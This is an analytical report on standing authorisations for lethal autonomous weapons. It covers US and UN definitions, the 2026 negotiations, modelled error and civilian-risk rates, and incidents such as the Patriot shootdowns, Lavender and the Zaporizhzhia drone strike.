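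A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The category includes missiles that lock on after launch, if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. If a scout has just seen four launchers in a small wood, a missile that searches the wood for 20 seconds will probably find those four. If it circled over the whole district for hours, it could easily find others. The directive does not set a minimum probability or define how specific a "specific target group" must be.

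The launcher patrol is autonomous under these definitions. The directive does not prohibit a weapon for being autonomous, but it requires that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the appropriate level varies with the system, the mission and even between functions of the same weapon. For example, defending against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the time of use than operating a loitering munition in a city.

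The same article interprets the standard as requiring that people can override the weapon when necessary. The directive's definitions suggest a looser standard, because they treat weapons with a human override as only one type of autonomous weapon. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further input. The patrol could meet this requirement if the drones reliably stopped after 72 hours and stayed inside the 20 by 20 kilometre area, since the commander intended those limits.

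The classification mainly determines whether senior officials must review a weapon. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and officials at the same level must approve it again before forces receive it. They check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgement and that the weapon has been through realistic testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, such as those that protect crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if they have no mode designed for autonomous operation, which gives developers a reason to argue that an operator selects the targets.

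The Lieber Institute article, published in May 2026, still describes the 2023 version as the basis of American policy. Two months later, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the definitions needed an update because there was no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

### Paragraph 25 of the expert group's report

The UN expert group worked on its own definition for three years and was still revising it in the final week. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a paper of suggestions by the chair on paragraph 25 alone, dated 31 August. The group adopted its report four days later.

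The adopted paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The GGE on LAWS's earlier December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), had added that a human operator setting the target's parameters does not by itself exclude a weapon from the definition. Under that sentence, the British minister's 2013 assurance about who sets the parameters of automatic defences would not exclude those weapons.

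The final version also excludes a weapon from the definition if people have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The weapon remains within the definition if they have determined only a set of potential targets, or the characteristics of such targets. Delegations asked what "specific group of targets" meant, and the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, answered for the record a few hours before the group adopted the report.

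According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the group must be one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they had identified. A category or class does not qualify if the weapon determines which objects within it to attack. On this reading, the patrol's order concerns a class, because the commander specified "rocket launchers" and the drone found the vehicle.

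Nobody objected when the chair invited comments. Only Turkey spoke, and it began by saying it would not discuss paragraph 25. The lack of objection gives the chair's reading some weight, but the chair offered it as a statement at a meeting, and the report is not a treaty. Turkey also put on record that it considers the paragraph descriptive and open to change.

The chair added that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Here the report differs from the American directive, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only chosen targets. Suppose a guided bomb has software that can find another target when it loses the first, and an air force always keeps that function switched off. The air force could say that it intends the bomb to hit only chosen targets, but the bomb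 would still have the capability that paragraph 25 describes.

This makes the exclusion hard to apply. The drones in the patrol can search for launchers whatever the commander orders, so on a strict reading they are autonomous weapons even when the commander sends them against four vehicles in a scout's photograph. A government could object that the exclusion would then cover hardly any modern drone, and that the order for each attack should decide whether the drones count as autonomous weapons. The chair said only that the sentences should be read together and consistently.

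In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Sari points out that earlier drafts required the weapon's components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a program elsewhere may check it, and a third device may fire, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that people cannot always determine in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. It may be equally hard to establish afterwards whether staff chose a formation or a program assembled it for them.

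### Passing off a class as a chosen group

All the orders in the table use the same drones and target profile. The table classifies each order under the chair's reading and does not apply the stricter argument about capability.

| Order | What people have determined | What the drones determine | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the four launchers now parked in the quarry | Four vehicles that staff can see | Which drone attacks which launcher | Chosen group |
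| Destroy the four launchers that left the quarry this morning | Four vehicles whose position nobody knows | Which vehicles to treat as those four | Chosen group only if the drones can tell them from other launchers |
| Destroy the launchers of the enemy's 4th Battery | A unit that staff know from intelligence reports | Which vehicles to treat as part of the unit | Class, unless the drones can recognise the unit |
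| Destroy any launcher in the area for 72 hours | A description, an area and a period | Which vehicles to attack | Class |

The order against the 4th Battery shows how a commander might relabel a class of targets as a chosen target. The drones recognise launchers by their outline, heat and tubes, which are the same in every battery, so they would also attack a launcher from the 5th Battery if it drove into the area. The order seems to fit the chair's example, because a battery is a military formation and the staff have identified this one, but naming it would not change what the drones attack.

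A reviewer can therefore check an order by asking what the weapon would do if another object of the same kind appeared. People have chosen the group if the weapon would leave the new object alone because it has kept the chosen vehicles in view or can recognise them individually. If it would attack the new object, it is searching for a class, however precisely the order names the enemy unit. The check also identifies cases where the weapon starts with a chosen group and then loses track of it. For example, if four launchers disappear into a forest and come out among six others, a drone with only a general profile cannot distinguish the four the commander chose.

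Under the new label, a lorry driver would face the same danger as under the original order, but the commander could claim that the weapon was not autonomous. Suppose the staff know that exactly four launchers are in the area but have lost track of them, and they write an order against "these four". The profile from the earlier example would still match, on average, 3.6 launchers and two of the 200 lorries.

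Software could also select the group and leave a person only to approve it. For example, software might mark 60 vehicles as launchers and an officer might approve the whole list in ten seconds. It is doubtful that the officer has "determined" the group in the chair's sense, even though the order resembles one against a chosen group because each vehicle is identified and an officer has authorised the attacks. A sentence in a July 2024 draft addressed a related problem by including weapons that need only nominal human input after activation. Article 36 (2024) supported the sentence as protection against loopholes and bad-faith interpretations. The sentence was no longer in the draft by December 2025.

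The distinction is therefore fairly clear in principle, and a commander could not honestly apply the chair's explanation to "all launchers in this area". It is much weaker in practice, because the army that writes the order also decides whether it covers a chosen target or a class of targets. To check that decision, outsiders would need to know what the staff had seen before launch and how the drones recognised their targets, and armies rarely publish either.

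### What the report asks of people

Once a weapon counts as autonomous, the report's provisions on human judgement and control apply. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, the chair asked in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. Standing authorisations are lawful only if people can exercise that control beforehand.

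The December 2025 draft allowed for control in advance but specified what it should include. States were to keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and have a human assess the legal obligations. Those responsible had to be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, with limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. The weapon was not to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. People had to be able to deactivate it in time, unless it could destroy or disable itself.

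The patrol's order contains all four limits, and the draft set no numerical limit that 72 hours or three strikes would exceed. The commander would have had difficulty meeting the draft's requirement to anticipate the effects adequately, because some of the lorries will match the profile. The draft also called for a defined perimeter and use only against military objects, to reduce the likelihood of civilian harm.

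Most of these measures remained in paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep them, including assurances that only a human could change the target and mission parameters. The ICRC wanted to restore the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which was no longer in the July draft.

Delegations removed more provisions during the last week. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the June draft with the final report, which became public on 14 September. The final report dropped the limit on the number of engagements and the rule against material changes to a weapon's target or mission parameters without human action or approval. It also no longer required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

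Another deletion bears more directly on standing authorisations. Earlier drafts prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. According to the magazine, Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information they have, but does not make lawful use conditional on foreseeing the weapon's effects. The United States considered the prohibition redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the text had long been in the draft without any delegation objecting and fully reflected existing duties.

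Israel is right that unexpected things happen in war and that the law judges commanders on what they could know. But the prohibition did not demand perfect foresight, because it referred to what the law already requires. With the prohibition removed, the report no longer states the ICRC's central point, that a commander who cannot foresee and limit what a weapon will do should not use it. Other rules still forbid indiscriminate attacks.

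The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that when the chair later presented the adopted report, the summary still included a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and measures for exercising them. Delegations had argued over the order of those words. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", and supporters of that order, including Portugal and Pakistan, did not want "control" to stand without "human". A UN transcript shows that Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In March the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

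The difference between judgement and control matters for an advance order. In Pakistan's account, as Hankyoreh 21 describes it, judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers, for example by starting or stopping an attack or by setting its area, duration and target characteristics. The patrol's commander exercises some control by setting the limits. Whether the commander has also exercised judgement depends on whether somebody can answer those questions for a class of targets before any particular vehicle has been identified.

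Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the final report does not reflect all the group's progress but is still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Turkey, Russia and Britain on advance authorisation

On the afternoon before the adoption, Turkey stated that it understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had previously authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Dodging a missile or flying around a storm does not involve choosing a target, but the word "including" leaves room for other functions. A drone that selects a launcher inside the commander's area is also acting within parameters that a person authorised. Turkey added that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control in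 every phase of a weapon's use.

At that point, paragraph 36(d) seems to have been the clause on changes to mission parameters. If Hankyoreh 21 is right that this clause is missing from the published report, delegations must have dropped it that evening. Turkey's statement would then be about a deleted clause. The statement binds no other state, but it is still good evidence that Turkey considers advance authorisation compatible with human control.

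Russia went further a week later and said each state should decide the specific forms and methods of control. Under that approach, a government could treat the signature on a 72-hour order as sufficient control without persuading anyone else.

Britain has also accepted that people can exercise control in advance. In a 2022 policy on military AI, its Ministry of Defence required human involvement appropriate to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's operational parameters. The policy is more careful than the minister's 2013 assurance because the involvement must suit the context, but it lets the government decide when parameters alone are enough. During the September talks, British diplomats did not publicly press for stricter wording. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*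 (2026) records that the British delegate first responded to the shortened draft by saying it was clearer and more concise and reflected the balance of concerns in the room.

### The review conference of November 2026

The report then went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva for a decision. JURIST names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. But decisions require consensus among 128 parties, so a single objection could block the proposal.

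Løvold describes how the text weakened over five days. On the Monday, Russia blocked the conference agenda. A clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Delegates were also considering a sentence under which the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

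On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", which few people in the room could explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to any negotiations, and the parties settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

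The United States resisted for a different reason. In line with its long-standing argument that no single threshold of control suits every weapon and mission, it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia maintained that existing law already covers the technology. Most participating governments answered that this law was not designed for automated targeting decisions.

The expert group must now draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to look for rules elsewhere. They could write paragraph 25 and the chair's explanation into a treaty outside the convention, where neither Russia nor the United States would have a veto, but it would bind only the states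 that joined it.

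## How fast an advance judgement goes out of date

In its December 2025 draft, the UN expert group asked that those responsible for an autonomous weapon be able to adequately anticipate its effects. For the launcher patrol, this means forecasting on the first day what the drones will find on the third. How good that forecast is depends on the sensors and on how quickly conditions in the area change after the drones take off.

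In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt suggests thinking about control along the whole path of an action, from the decision to its consequences. Control over a projectile depends on how long that path takes and on the uncertainties that could affect the outcome. Uncertainty often grows with time, but not always. A missile's hour-long flight to a remote radar mast involves much less uncertainty than a drone's two-minute search of a crowded market, because the mast will not move and few people go there.

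Devitt notes that when the situation changed after a long-range weapon was launched, people have usually accepted the resulting harm as terrible but not immoral, because whoever fired the weapon had acted on the best knowledge they had. That excuse works when the change was hard to foresee. But a commander who sends out a patrol for three days can foresee that something will probably change, even without knowing what.

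### More traffic, more mistakes

In an example with invented figures, set in a busier area than the one with 200 lorries, the drones' sensors examine 500 vehicles over 72 hours, of which 10 are launchers. The target profile matches 95 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the other vehicles. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if the number of other vehicles quadruples and nothing else changes.

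| | Expected traffic | Other traffic quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers examined | 10 | 10 |
| Other vehicles examined | 490 | 1,960 |
| Correct matches | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False matches | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| Share of matches that are false | 34% | 67% |
| Expected mistakes in three strikes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Chance that all three strikes hit launchers | 29% | 3% |

In the last two rows, the drones are assumed to strike at random among the matches. As in the earlier example of the refugees' lorries, the weapon and the order have not changed, but the commander who expected one mistake should now expect two.

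To keep the share of false matches at 34 per cent in the heavier traffic, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. To reduce the share to one match in 20, they would need a rate of about 0.1 per cent in the expected traffic and about 0.026 per cent in the heavier traffic. Rates that low are hard to demonstrate. If staff show the drones a number of civilian vehicles and none matches, a standard rule of thumb is that the true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than three divided by that number. Staff would therefore have to test about 3,000 vehicles without a false match to demonstrate a rate of 0.1 per cent, and nearly 12,000 to demonstrate 0.026 per cent. The test vehicles would also have to resemble the ones on the enemy's roads.

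The forecast can also fail if fewer launchers come than expected. With only two launchers among the original traffic, the drones would make on average 1.9 correct matches and 4.9 false ones, so 72 per cent of matches would be wrong. If an order allowed many strikes, each launcher destroyed would leave a higher proportion of lorries among the vehicles still to come, so later matches would be more likely to be false.

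GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, contrasts weapons that keep learning in the field with systems that finish learning before deployment, after which their performance measures stay constant. Banning learning in the field would be a sensible precaution, but the share of wrong matches would still change when the traffic changes.

### How long an empty area stays empty

If the commander sends the patrol only where there are no civilians, as the ICRC wants, the order depends on civilians staying out. Suppose, again inventing the figure, that there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that civilians enter. The probability that none have entered after a given number of hours is 0.98 raised to the power of that number, which is 96 per cent after 2 hours, 62 per cent after 24 and 23 per cent after 72. After 35 hours, civilians are more likely than not to have entered.

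The result depends on the hourly figure, which staff would find very hard to measure in enemy-held territory. GIGA argues that autonomous weapons face the fewest problems in demilitarised zones, more on a moving front line and the most in cities. It gives reasons for this ranking but no measurements. The same ranking plausibly applies to how fast conditions change. The table shows the probability that an area has stayed free of civilians at three invented rates.

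| Chance each hour that civilians enter | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 2% | 96% | 89% | 62% | 23% |
| 10% | 81% | 53% | 8% | Under 1% |

Three days at the lowest rate carry about the same risk as seven hours at the middle rate, or less than an hour and a half at the highest. Saying that another unit safely used a 72-hour order is therefore a weak defence of a new one, unless civilians were equally unlikely to enter both areas.

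### What renewal buys

Suppose the commander replaces the 72-hour order with twelve six-hour orders. Before each renewal, staff check the whole area and end the patrol permanently if they find civilians. At the 2 per cent rate, the probability that civilians enter at some point in the three days is still 77 per cent, but the drones spend less time hunting among them. Averaged over all patrols, including those on which no civilians appear, this time is about 34 hours under the single order and less than three hours with renewals and perfect checks.

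Because staff will often call off the patrol early, it will search for about 40 hours on average instead of 72. Some launchers will get through in the hours it no longer covers.

The benefit also depends on how reliable the checks are. If each check has only an even chance of noticing civilians, the average exposure rises to roughly seven hours. Without any checks, it returns to 34 hours. Good checks are difficult when a patrol is jammed, because staff cannot use the drones' cameras to see who has entered the area. They would need another aircraft, a satellite image or a scout.

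Shorter periods do much less to prevent mistakes that come from the target profile. In the example with 490 other vehicles, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that this traffic quadruples and stays that way. If the three strikes are equally likely to come at any time in the 72 hours, the commander should expect about 1.5 mistakes. Confining all three strikes to the first six hours after a traffic count reduces this to about 1.1. Even if the count could never go out of date, the expected number would still be 1.0, most of the original 1.5, because a third of the matches were wrong from the start.

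### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the area is certain to be empty at the start. If the scout's first report has only a 90 per cent chance of being right, every probability falls by a tenth, and the probability after 72 hours is 21 per cent.

An order to attack before any target is known rests on several assumptions. The commander may be assuming that there will be no ceasefire and that the enemy will not start using a civilian lorry that looks like a launcher. If three independent assumptions each have a 2 per cent chance of failing every hour, the probability that all three still hold after 24 hours is 23 per cent. A single assumption with the same failure rate would take 72 hours to reach that probability.

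The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the chance that civilians who enter an area will leave again. If there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that they leave, the probability that the area is empty at hour 72 is about 83 per cent, not 23 per cent. The 83 per cent figure applies to whether civilians are at risk when a drone fires at that hour, and the 23 per cent figure to whether they were at risk at any point up to then.

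Real changes also come in clusters. Traffic falls during a night curfew and rises on market day, and an enemy advance may send a whole district's residents onto the roads within an hour. The patrol can also cause changes, since its first explosion may bring an ambulance or frighten families out of their homes. The second strike could then be more dangerous than the first, although the model treats them alike.

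False matches can cluster too. With the original traffic, and if mistakes are independent, all three strikes would hit the wrong vehicle on about 4 per cent of patrols. But if most of the false matches come from one firm's pipe lorries, and those lorries travel in convoy, the drones could use all three strikes on the convoy. A commander who knew only the average error rate would not expect this.

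### Camouflage, weather and unfamiliar views

The model holds the sensor's detection and false-match rates fixed, but the enemy has good reasons to change them. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested how well software recognises camouflaged military vehicles. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of vehicles without camouflage, 24 for each of 15 types. Its performance fell substantially on 303 photographs from the internet of vehicles covered with branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

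Stein and colleagues then used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. They measured the results by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for both finding objects and labelling them correctly. The score rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Multi-spectral camouflage was harder to imitate, and the score rose by only 4.4 points even after they had adjusted the AI using 14 pairs of images. An army can therefore recover some of the lost performance if it knows what the enemy's camouflage looks like, but not for drones that are already in the air when the enemy introduces a new kind.

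These results do not give a false-match rate for a patrol. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which people could still see the vehicles clearly. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart, since six of the seven types in the camouflage test had a turret, a barrel and tracks. Confusing one enemy howitzer with another usually harms no civilians. An army may also have far more than 24 pictures of each vehicle.

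Camouflage can make a patrol more dangerous to civilians even if it never makes a lorry look like a launcher. If it reduces the share of launchers that the drones detect from 95 to 50 per cent, the drones will make five correct matches and still make 4.9 false ones, so about half of all matches will be wrong. Staff might respond to the missed launchers by accepting weaker matches, and the drones would then mistake more lorries for launchers.

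Stein and colleagues did not test decoys, which affect the patrol differently. Suppose the enemy sets out 10 dummy launchers that match the profile as often as real ones do. Of three strikes chosen at random, about 1.2 would hit launchers, 1.2 dummies and 0.6 other vehicles. The decoys could make the roads safer by drawing some strikes away from lorries, but they would increase the danger to residents if the enemy put them beside houses. Devitt describes a different deception, in which an enemy feeds a tank crew false images of civilians so that the crew will hold fire.

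People can try to hide from recognition software too. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a method for designing wearable patterns that made several detectors significantly less likely to find people from the air. Such patterns would matter more for a weapon that targets soldiers than for the launcher patrol.

The evidence on weather and darkness is weaker. Shuvo and Panth (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, tested detection of military objects in drone pictures, which is closer to the patrol's task. But they altered the pictures to simulate night vision, thermal cameras and poor visibility. Simulation can reveal obvious weaknesses, but it cannot establish how the drones would perform on a wet night, when a launcher's engine may be cold and a lorry's hot.

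Radar avoids some of these problems because it can form images in nearly any weather or light. The software usually searches a large scene for possible targets, discards those that look like background clutter, and then classifies the rest. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, reviewed about 260 pieces of research and concluded that such systems are still challenging to use in real operations. They say the systems should cope with unfamiliar types of target and imaging conditions, changes in a target's position, partial concealment and jamming. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) notes that radar looking down from a higher angle records shorter shadows, which could make a familiar vehicle look different from the training images.

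Together, these studies give a commander good reason not to assume that a rate measured on one set of images will hold on another. They are much less useful for estimating the danger to civilians, because most test whether software finds or identifies a military target, not how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for one. Armies may have better systems and figures than those in published research, but outsiders cannot check them.

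### The test near Bakhmut

The reported Ukrainian test in mid-2024 took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which relays the *New Scientist* report, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in an autonomous "Terminator Mode". The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said nobody had any connection to the drones or could see their video. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

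People had fixed the number of drones, the area and the mode in advance, but they seem to have set hardly any limit on the type of target. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", which would leave no exception for a wounded or surrendering soldier. Wilkins writes in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* that nobody has identified the AI model.

Wilkins's title overstates the evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not officially confirmed the test and that the claim came from Kokhanovskyy. It adds that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs, videos or other records of an attack. The published accounts do not establish what the other drones hit, if anything, or whether any civilians were nearby. Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many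 people and vehicles the drones examined.

The test is also poor evidence about long authorisations. Wilkins writes that the drone was to circle for roughly ten minutes before it began its search, while other accounts say the flight lasted ten minutes. Either way, the interval was probably much closer to a Harpy's than to the patrol's. At the 2 per cent hourly rate, an assumption that held at launch would have a more than 99 per cent chance of still holding ten minutes later. If the attack was reckless, that was probably because the drones were allowed to kill whatever they found, and much less because the decision had gone out of date.

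### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), concluded that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without an operator.

The evidence for autonomy is fairly detailed. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones contained small Nvidia computers. The computer from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images it used to stay on course and code that they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

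The investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, here the petrol station, and that the drone picks an object to hit, such as a propane tank, as it approaches. People had therefore chosen the place, the route and the kind of object, and the drone chose the specific object. Its task was much narrower than the patrol's, which was to search 400 square kilometres. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) correctly writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators selected a target category and not a victim, but they had also selected a petrol station in a city, where anyone would expect to find people.

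The drone seems not to have reached its target. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded close by. If so, the three people died because of a navigation failure, and the strike does not show whether the software could tell a propane tank from something else. A shorter time limit would not have saved them, since the danger to civilians was foreseeable at launch. The choice of target may also have been unlawful, because Meduza gives no military reason for attacking the petrol station, and a petrol station that serves only civilians is not a military objective.

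Some uncertainty remains about what happened. The findings come from Ukrainian officials, experts and investigators, whose country is at war with Russia. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, but the *New York Times* article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. Meduza reports that some of the AI-equipped drones exploded during the attack and others failed to detonate, but gives no tally of their targets. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) is rightly cautious in saying that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

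Russia may have been repeating such attacks for some time. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine has also been running tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently, with no reported deaths. Until now, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

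Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly without a link, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards. The unencrypted computer that Ukrainians recovered from a Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception, because it revealed what people had loaded before launch. But whoever ordered the next Russian wave would have had no pictures of what the last one had hit, unless another aircraft had been watching.

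## Whether approving or supervising each strike gives more control

A video link would have let an operator see what those drones were about to hit. That protects civilians only if the operator notices a mistake and acts on it in time. Much of the case against standing authorisations depends on the assumption that a person who approves or supervises each strike will notice mistakes and act in time. Accidents, reported practice and experiments all give reasons to doubt this, and suggest what the people who failed to do so lacked.

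### Two aircraft that Patriot crews shot down

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was coming in to land, killing its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the crew. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft also failed to answer an electronic identification request, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning in the cockpit.

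The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Other accounts differ. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, gives less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The board's figure deserves the most weight because the board had the accident data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

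The crew had a minute, which is a long time in air defence, but they were poorly prepared and equipped to use it. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have. The board thought that seeing more of it would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

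The board describes the crew launching the missile themselves, so the accident is evidence about approving a strike as much as about supervising one. Several of the eight contributory factors it listed were in place before the Tornado appeared on the screen, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the narrower American inquiry found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody was charged or disciplined. Requiring human approval therefore did not prevent the error or lead the army to hold anyone at fault.

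On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By then the army had told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. ARI draws on a study by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the army, to explain why this did not help. The tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the battery fired automatically. The director either did not know this would happen or had forgotten under pressure. A supervisor who misunderstands a weapon's mode can start an attack by accident, just as a commander can sign an advance order without understanding what it permits.

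### Lavender and the 20-second check

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), written with the news site Local Call, reported on a program of that name that the Israeli army was using in Gaza. The article relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The program was trained on data about known members, such as their communication patterns. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

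One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". For suspected junior members, the only required identity check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check would detect the error if a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. After checking identity, officers were supposed to examine the expected civilian harm. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks.

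The army rejected this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people who may be attacked. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

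The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but both could be partly true about the checks, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the army opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That criticism would apply even if analysts spent an hour checking each name.

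If the officers are right, the most important approval came before any of the 20-second checks. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then gave general permission to act on Lavender's results. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. But one officer said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Staff would then have been relying on a test of a stricter target profile than the one they were using.

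That makes Lavender awkward evidence for either side. It suggests that a person who approves every strike may add almost no control. But it also shows an army authorising attacks on a class of people in advance, based on a single test, and then changing the class.

### What is known about the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that this was a US airstrike and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises these findings, which are the firmest made public. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members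 of Congress had demanded the Pentagon's own inquiry in July. The Pentagon had still not published it in late October.

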